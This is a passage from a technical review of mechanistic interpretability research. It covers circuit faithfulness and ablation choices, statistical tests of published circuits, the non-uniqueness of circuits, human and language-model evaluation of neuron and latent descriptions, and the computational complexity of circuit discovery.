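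The description of what a faithful set of parts does can also be wrong. Mueller and colleagues test descriptions separately. One description is that some direction in a model's activations records whether to carry a one when adding. To test it, they run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replace that direction's value with its value from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the description is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method did well on this example. The results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and the best methods in Llama averaged 52% accuracy across layers. Descriptions of how models pick a multiple-choice answer did much better. Across these tests, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

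### What to put in place of the missing parts

A circuit can pass or fail depending on which values replace the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they replaced nodes or edges, whether they used averages or values from another prompt, and whether they treated each token position separately.

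They then re-tested Wang and colleagues' circuit. Its score, originally 87%, ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on these choices. The score was higher when they ablated edges rather than nodes, and when they used averages rather than values from single corrupted prompts. It was lower when they ablated at every position. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit by edges and positions, so a test that ablates edges at specific positions should represent their claim best. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

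The order of the calculation also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher figures. Even with the method held fixed, scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which makes it hard to use the circuit to explain one particular answer.

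A tiny transformer shows why there may be no neutral choice of replacement value. Its makers didn't train it but compiled its weights from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it gives the head each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt with the same layout, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another such prompt changes nothing, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the positions, so under that method the edge must be included. This difference also explains why ACDC did poorly with corrupted-prompt values on models of this kind. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one. When Miller and colleagues instead compared results with the circuit that corrupted-prompt values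 imply, all three algorithms they tried recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation is part of the task. If the ablation uses zeros, a circuit for the Mary and John task must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Averages over similar sentences already supply that machinery's usual input, so the circuit only has to select which name to output.

In the same year Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that one choice is better than the others. Ablating a component can hurt the model by deleting information it needs. It can also hurt by what they call spoofing: the replacement value carries information of its own, so later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a mixture that never came up in training. Only the deletion tells us how important the component is. They keep spoofing low by replacing component $A$ with the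 constant that does the least damage,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance from the unaltered output. Zeros and averages are constants too, so they can't do better than the best constant. A value drawn at random from other prompts can't either, because its expected loss is an average over constants.

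On the Mary and John task, the typical component's measured importance under this method was 11% of that under zero ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. If the argument is sound, most of the damage researchers had recorded was spoofing. The method also reduced the loss of the best circuit with 1,000 edges, by 32% compared with using values from matched corrupted prompts, 62% compared with averages, and 88% compared with values from random prompts.

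The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compares better with other circuits when optimal constants are used. Under the older methods, circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% lower loss than the hand-found one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of equal size was only 29% better. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since people who understood the mechanism chose the hand-found circuit's edges. This argument is somewhat circular, because it judges a measure by how well an already trusted circuit scores on it. The constants are also fitted to the task. They can't carry the information that distinguishes Mary from John, but they can hold the model in a state where it is about to output a name, so the choice of constants still partly determines what the circuit has to explain.

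Researchers still don't agree on which values should replace the activations outside a circuit. Gao and colleagues chose averages for their sparse models because values from corrupted prompts let circuits omit too much. In their set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching from the partner prompt therefore supplies the name, so the circuit can leave out the part that copies it. Such circuits got good scores easily but were unsatisfying to read. Gao and colleagues say their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

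MIB fixes one corrupted prompt for each original so that all circuits are tested on the same pairs. Circuits found by ablating with values from corrupted prompts scored better than those found with averages or optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses corrupted-prompt values, so the result doesn't show which ablation is right.

The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a model picks up off-by-one addition from examples in its prompt. Ablating the heads responsible cut its accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values from a matched prompt. When an effect is that large, the ablation method can change little. Most effects are smaller, and recent papers still compare methods.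 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages because zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports how its effects vary under three interventions on the same heads.

### Better than a random circuit?

If a circuit recovers 87% of the model's score, it is hard to say whether that is impressive without knowing what other circuits recover. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues provide a basis for comparison in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The circuit hypothesis is that language models carry out their abilities mainly through small sub-networks. The researchers derived three strict tests from it and applied them to six published circuits.

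The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit outscores the model. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and the researchers allowed ten percentage points either way. The independence test removes the circuit and scores what remains of the model on each prompt. If the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, those scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. For minimality, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's edges, and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this many times to learn how much the score changes when an unnecessary edge is removed. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that, and the circuit fails the test if it has even one such edge.

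Two of the six circuits came from compiled transformers with known programs, and both passed all three tests, which is some evidence that the tests work. None of the four circuits that people had found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text (it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "Dursley" as the last word), passed the other two tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The Mary and John circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit for predicting that a war begun in 1973 ended in a later year.

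The failures of minimality were large. About half the edges in the circuit for years could be removed without changing its faithfulness, as could about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit. Passing the other two strict tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their tests would miss a real one. The equivalence test would also pass a circuit that badly overshoots the model on half the prompts and badly undershoots it on the rest. The spread of single-prompt scores that Miller and colleagues found suggests this could happen in practice.

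The published circuits did well on less strict tests, in which Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output until they reached a given size. The Mary and John circuit and the circuit for years were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits that large can still lack an important edge. The induction and documentation circuits did better than random circuits with 30% of the edges.

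Removing the circuit gave less clear results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage. For the Mary and John circuit and the circuit for years, replacing the entire model's activations with corrupted-prompt values did less damage than replacing the circuit's alone. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal can't serve as the only test of a circuit, particularly with corrupted-prompt values. Arora and colleagues report this damage alongside faithfulness, with the fully ablated model's score as the target.

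Circuits easily beat random circuits of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beats all 100 random sets of edges it is compared with. The comparison is lopsided because the circuits came from a search for edges that work and the random sets did not. Drori's nonsense circuit would presumably have beaten them too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* makes a fairer comparison. It reruns the whole selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair of prompts are interchangeable, and checks whether the real result stands out. As the paper notes, standing out still doesn't show that the selected parts are minimal or that no other set would do as well.

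### Eighty-five circuits for one function

To count how many other sets would work as well, researchers need a network small enough to test them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

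They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron to match its activity. On average, 535.8 assignments fitted each circuit perfectly, giving 45,543 explanations for one very small network. They also wrote down two different logical procedures for XOR and looked for places in the network that, under intervention, behaved like each procedure's intermediate steps. This didn't give a unique explanation either, because both procedures fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

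As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The larger figures are undercounts because the researchers skipped the densest circuits. No network had only one explanation of this kind. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate.

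Some of this variety is probably harmless. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by an edge that does nothing. A circuit also passes if it gives the right answer, however different its raw output. Scoring raw outputs and requiring that the network fail without the circuit would rule out some circuits. More than one may still pass, though, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the sparsest would solve the problem. They see no good reason to discard an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

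Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so we don't know whether the problem is as bad there. Méloux and colleagues did test a somewhat larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They accept that large models might differ, but want anyone who thinks so to show why the problem would disappear.

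Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatist can accept one that isn't, provided it predicts what the model will do or lets someone control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe different underlying entities. For people who want to know what the network is really doing, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or using several independent kinds of test. They acknowledge that even these stricter approaches may not produce a unique answer.

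If a circuit for a medical answer passes the tests and contains no path from the patient's age, it shows that the model's parts can produce that answer without the age. This doesn't establish that the model ignored the age, because another circuit that passes equally well might use it.

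## Whether people and language models can say what a part does

Researchers test whether a person or language model understands a component by showing them its behavior on some inputs and asking them to predict its behavior on others. Most of these tests score one neuron, dictionary entry or weight at a time, and researchers then average the scores over a sample. A good average doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the circuit those parts belong to.

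### Predicting activity from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads text excerpts marked with a neuron's activity on each token and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". A second copy of GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and estimates the neuron's activity on each token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activity. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those people wrote.

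A wrong description can score perfectly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five in which the neuron is most active and five chosen at random, so the mistake shows up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

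$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p,$$

or about half a percent when $p$ is one in a thousand.

Huang and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the descriptions of 300 neurons. They chose these from the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all descriptions. They had another language model write sentences containing what each description covered, and they searched ordinary text for things outside the description that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron.

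A person or language model can correctly describe when a neuron is active without identifying what its activity does. Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons' activity by running the model on "The year after 2000 is", storing a neuron's value, and inserting it while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer no more often than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant tokens changed it much more often, but only when hundreds were used, and the researchers found no task where changing one neuron was enough. The poor results are therefore partly due to describing neurons one at a time, because even a perfect description of one neuron won't predict a visible effect if hundreds share its job.

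More recent work tries to describe effects directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a 2025 paper, trains an explainer model to predict the effects of activation patching, such as how the output changes when one activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the corresponding one in "Paris is the capital of".

### Spotting the intruder

A low simulation score may mean that the neuron is hard to interpret, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-4 predicted badly from a good description. Intruder detection avoids this problem because it doesn't use a description. It is based on a 2009 test of topic models, in which people picked out the word that didn't belong with the others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted it to the dictionary entries, or latents, of sparse autoencoders.

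The rater reads five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent and have the responsible tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one, and has random tokens highlighted. For a latent that responds to days of the week, the four excerpts might highlight "Wednesday" or "Friday" and the intruder might highlight "Philadelphia". A rater who guesses would find the intruder 20% of the time. The other four excerpts all come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activity, so the test can also cover weak activity, where a latent's meaning is usually hardest to see.

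Human raters found the intruder 65% of the time, averaged over 56 latents from a small language model, and 78% of the time when the latent was most active. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. The raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so people new to the task might do worse.

A rater can pass the test by noticing something the excerpts have in common, without knowing what the latent responds to. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't". A rater could find the intruder every time because it lacks the word "stop", and never learn that "don't" matters. Paulo and Belrose chose not to use verbal descriptions because they doubt that everything a person can recognise can be described briefly.

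Researchers still use intruder detection, including on pieces of a model's parameters. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, and calls a latent interpretable if raters find the intruder at least half the time. Only 61 of the 141 latents tested met a weaker requirement, that raters do better than chance by a statistically significant margin.

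### Choosing between two images

Vision researchers had already been testing single units on people for some years. In the usual test, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be correct half the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. The models range from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

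People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Larger models and models with more training data were no easier to understand, and the newest designs were slightly harder to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest. If a unit is about as readable in a small network as in a large one, the proposal to interpret small models extracted from large ones can help only by reducing the number of units and connections to read. The evidence covers only vision models, all of them tiny by today's standards.

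The 80% accuracy also depended on using the most extreme images in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose the two new images from slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activity, accuracy dropped sharply for both models they retested. Participants had learnt what activates a unit most, but much less about how it ordinarily behaves.

People could answer some of the questions correctly without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, above the expected 50%, because people could still rule out an image by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32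 scored 80%, but after subtracting these baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead by about three points.

In Colin and colleagues' own tests, participants see examples of what activates a feature, then either click where they expect it in a new image or describe it in words, so they can't succeed by eliminating a wrong option. Features from four large general-purpose models were generally harder to locate and describe than those from an ordinary image classifier of the same size. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, so asking people whether an explanation seems clear can't replace testing whether they understand it. They were most confident about the features of one model, DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for locating features and for agreement between people's descriptions.

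### Language models as judges

A model has too many units for people to test them all, so language models now do most of the judging. Two common tests give the judge a written description of a unit and require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge predicts whether the unit activates anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the judge predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

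Capable language models agree with people fairly well when judging what a part does. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the correlation with human accuracy on each latent was 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Between two people, on a smaller set, it was 0.87. People mostly scored higher than Claude, so Claude was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see. In *RouterInterp* (2026), which describes how a model sends text to different specialised sub-networks, a language-model judge agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other, though only two people rated each example.

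Language-model judges agree less with people about whether a plan for checking an explanation is sound. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between people and language-model judges was 0.75 for descriptions of circuits, 0.86 for task accuracy, and 0.48 for the soundness of validation plans. People also agreed less with one another about the plans.

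Language models can also describe an activation without first looking at examples of what triggers it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses a method in which one model turns an activation into text and a second turns the text back into an activation. The descriptions are readable and informative, but some contain false claims about the input, and further training does not make such claims less common.

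A judge that agrees perfectly with people can still give high scores to parts of a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers made copies of the models with random weights and trained sparse autoencoders on both versions. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in small models.

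The test can detect a complete lack of structure. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, scores fell almost to chance. An ordinary random network receives the same vector whenever "Wednesday" appears, and enough information about that vector survives the random layers for an autoencoder to find a latent for "Wednesday". Such a latent is very easy to describe. Latents from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the fuzzing score doesn't measure this difference.

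### What a single weight is for

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test single weights, the smallest parts of a model, and judge each description by the weight's effect on predictions. They set a weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and measure how much the predictions change at each position. They give the positions that account for 90% of the change, each with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess at a rule that picks out those positions.

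Two checks decide whether a rule $f$ is any good. Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the model's normal loss and $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ its loss with the weight at zero everywhere. The researchers restore the weight only where the rule holds, which gives a loss of $\text{CE}_f$, and then only where it doesn't hold, which gives $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$. In a slightly rearranged form, the checks are

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_f}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_{\neg f}}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}.$$

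Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and the rule is "the token is `import` or `from`". If restoring the weight at those tokens leaves the loss 0.00002 above normal, the recovery is 0.95. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.00038 above normal, the inverse recovery is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse recovery, here 0.95. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. A rule that holds at random positions would score about 0.5 at most.

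The researchers applied this to OpenAI's weight-sparse coding model, to the sparse and dense models that Drori trained on simple stories, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because a weight counts only if its average score over ten more text samples is reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
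|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI coding model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. Drori's two models make the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed. That is well above the overall rate, but most of these weights still lack a reliable rule.

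The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules and what the rules can refer to. Changing the rule-writing model shifted them by up to 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could refer to tokens up to eight positions back. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find.

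The rates may also be too high, because most of the rules look up a single token, and Heap and colleagues found that random networks have many such features. A weight in a sparse network connects to very little, so it might matter at only a few tokens regardless of what the network learned. Shuffling the nonzero weights and repeating the test would help to show how much of the result comes from sparsity alone, but the study has no such control. It also has no test in which people use the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that even a correct rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

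### From readable parts to a readable whole

An average over parts depends on which parts are in the sample. The Boltz-1 study sampled only latents that are active fairly rarely, after an earlier comparison of frequently active ones found almost none that were clearly interpretable. Colin and colleagues excluded features active on more than a tenth of image patches, though this removed at most about 90 candidates per model. Parts that are active all the time may well contribute to a large share of a model's answers, so leaving them out could make the model look easier to understand than it is. Weighting each score by the part's effect on the output would help.

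Good labels for the parts can also leave their interaction unexplained. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", so "speech-verb detector" would be a reasonable label. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise its activity on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and the other three have narrower roles. A list of these roles gives detail that the label leaves out, but a reader would still have to work out how the weights' effects combine in a given sentence.

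The most direct way to test whether descriptions of parts together account for a model's behavior is to run the model on them. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each of the transcoder's 32,768 latents. Llama 3 8B then used each description and the text so far to estimate how active the latent should be. When these estimates replaced the real activity and the rest of the model ran as usual, the model performed about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero.

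The failure is mostly due to inactive latents far outnumbering active ones, since only 32 are active at any one token. A reader who correctly recognised 99% of the inactive latents would still raise more than 300 false alarms, ten times the number of active latents. The descriptions achieved about 80%, which means more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Rescaling the estimates so that most became zero removed many of these, but it also removed some correct detections. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B would presumably do better, but it would need to be extremely accurate on every latent.

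This arithmetic favours small circuits. With 30 latents to read, a reader who is 99% accurate on inactive ones would raise a false alarm about once every three tokens, and one who is 80% accurate would raise at most six per token. Reading errors accumulate with the number of parts, which is a reason to expect a part to be easier to understand than the whole. This advantage holds only if everything outside the circuit can stay fixed without changing the answer, and none of these studies ran the substitution on a circuit.

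Gao and colleagues came closer to testing a whole circuit. After working on one by hand for about a day, they correctly predicted that the coding model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. A full comprehension test would give some readers the circuit and others only examples of the model's behaviour, then compare their predictions on new prompts.

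## What it costs to find and check an explanation

Nobody knows in general how the effort of working out circuits by hand grows with the size of a model, but researchers can use complexity theory to analyze how the computation needed to explain a model grows. In this approach, they call a model interpretable if an algorithm can compute explanations of it quickly. They can then prove whether explaining one output takes less computation than explaining the whole function. This definition ignores whether anyone can read the explanation, which might list nearly every neuron.

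### Easy and hard questions

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes. A question is in P if some algorithm always answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. It is in NP if every "yes" has short evidence that an algorithm can check that quickly, however long the evidence takes to find. "Does this network contain ten neurons that, by themselves, give the same answer as the whole network on this image?" is in NP, because anyone who has the ten neurons can run them and compare the answers. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. "Does this circuit agree with the network on every possible image?" is in coNP, because one image on which they disagree proves that the answer is "no".

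The complete questions in a class are its hardest, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every other question in the class. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete question, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is thought to be harder still. It contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where checking a single choice is itself a coNP question. These classes describe the worst case, so an algorithm may still be fast on the networks people actually train.

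### One decision or every decision

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied explanations that list input features. Their models take $n$ features, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for the decision on input $x$ if holding those features at their values in $x$ guarantees the same output, whatever the others are:

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

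Here $x_S$ is the values $x$ gives to the features in $S$, and $z_{\bar S}$ is any choice of values for the other features. If the condition also holds for every $x$, the set is globally sufficient. The table shows how hard it is to check whether a proposed set is sufficient, and to decide whether a sufficient set with at most $k$ features exists.

| Model | Check, one decision | Check, all decisions | Smallest set, one decision | Smallest set, all decisions |
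|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | P | P | NP-complete | P |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. For a given decision, the weights show how far changing each feature could move the total toward the opposite output. An algorithm can hold the features with the largest possible effect fixed first and stop when the others can no longer change the output.

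The global question is harder because a feature with a small weight matters only if the other weights can bring the total close to the threshold. Suppose the weights are 6, 4 and 1 and the threshold is 8. The last feature matters only when the other two add up to exactly 7. Those two can only add up to 0, 4, 6 or 10, so the last feature never matters. With a hundred features and weights many digits long, checking the possible totals becomes the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem on which Bassan and colleagues base their proof.

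For decision trees and neural networks, the smallest sufficient set of features is harder to find for one decision than for all decisions. The number of smallest sufficient sets for one decision can grow exponentially with the number of features, $n$, and an algorithm may have to search through many candidates. There is only one minimal global set, because the features shared by any two globally sufficient sets are also globally sufficient. An algorithm can therefore check the features in any order, drop each one whose removal leaves a globally sufficient set, and always finish with the same set. This avoids the search over candidate sets, although for a neural network each of the $n$ checks is still coNP-complete.

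Bassan and colleagues also describe the global set in terms of contrastive sets. A set of features is contrastive for a decision if changing some of them can change the output. A globally sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set, since otherwise a change outside it could alter a decision. The smallest global set is therefore the smallest hitting set, meaning the smallest set that overlaps every contrastive set. In their example, the contrastive sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and their smallest hitting set is {2, 4}.

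That answer overlaps all three sets, but so do {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}, and the smallest global set should be unique. The example shows what a hitting set is, but its three sets can't be the full list for any function. If changing features 1 and 2 together changes the output, then changing them one after the other must change it at one of the steps. Only one feature changes at that step, so {1} or {2} belongs on the list as well.

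The same reasoning limits how useful the global result is. Any feature that ever makes a difference by itself must be in the global set, and Bassan and colleagues prove that the set contains nothing else. The global set is easier to find than a local set because it gives much less information, listing only the features the function ever depends on. In a majority vote among 101 people, for example, the global set is all 101 votes. If the vote was unanimous, any 51 of the votes are sufficient to explain the result, and there are about $2 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose them. For a language model, the global set would presumably include every position in the prompt.

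The order also depends on the question. Checking whether a feature is necessary for one decision of a neural network is in P, because one only has to change that feature and run the network again. Checking whether it is necessary for every decision is coNP-complete. For computing what share of all settings of the other features would leave the output unchanged, the local and global versions are equally hard for all three kinds of model.

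*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that the smallest global set is also unique only if every combination of features is allowed. If two features always have the same value, either can replace the other, so there are two smallest sets. When a compact program specifies which combinations can occur, finding a sufficient set within a given size goes from coNP-complete to $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Most sequences of words are gibberish, so a global explanation restricted to realistic prompts could lose the uniqueness that made it easier to find.

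Simas also measured how much the choice of inputs matters for a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 blocks of the image. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce the tree's predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to reproduce them on all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of block values. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block and that the tree classifies differently. The tree's structure made it possible to check all the combinations without running each one.

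### From features to components

When an explanation picks out components instead of input features, the local question (about one input) becomes easier than the global one (about all inputs). Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed networks made only of feed-forward layers, with single neurons as the components. They asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the network's output when everything else is removed. Deciding this is NP-complete for one input and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for all inputs.

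The order differs from the one for features because checking a circuit locally is much simpler. Checking a set of features means considering every value the other features could take, but the neurons outside a circuit are absent, so checking the circuit on one input takes one run. There is also no unique circuit to make the global search easier; Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits for XOR.

This partly supports rrenaud's idea that a part serving one query should be easier to deal with. However, NP-complete problems are still intractable in the worst case, and the result only covers finding the circuit, which is only part of the work. The smallest circuit for one input may also reveal little about the network, since it only has to be right for that input.

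The problem remains hard even when the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, the size of its weights and the size of the circuit are all small. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, under standard assumptions. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. Nor can a fast algorithm give the right answer with high probability, or on all but a few inputs. Counting the sufficient circuits, which would show whether a rough search is likely to find one, is also intractable.

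Other common questions are no easier. Deciding whether removing at most $u$ neurons can change the output is NP-complete for one input, and so is deciding whether patching at most $k$ neurons can make other inputs produce the same output as a given input. Finding a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit is NP-hard even for a single input. Those neurons would be good candidates for the steps a behaviour needs.

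Some more modest questions are feasible:

- An algorithm can quickly find neurons that are active above some level on one set of inputs and below it on another, because it only has to run the network and look.
- It can test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group, as long as the group is small enough to try all the combinations.
- It can find a circuit that is sufficient for one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal.

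They use this last result to explain the mixed record of circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm removes one edge at a time and runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unnecessary parts and may fail on other inputs. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found unnecessary edges in published circuits.

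The proofs don't rule out good heuristics for trained networks, which could have helpful structure that the worst cases lack. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. But they point out that NP-complete questions can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, and decades of work have produced solvers for these that often work well in practice. This option covers most of their local circuit questions, including the search for a sufficient circuit, but not the global version of that search.

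### Four strengths of minimality

"Minimal" can mean several things between quasi-minimal and smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four with a toy network that has two inputs and six nodes:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six nodes. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its nodes is $x_2$ for every input.

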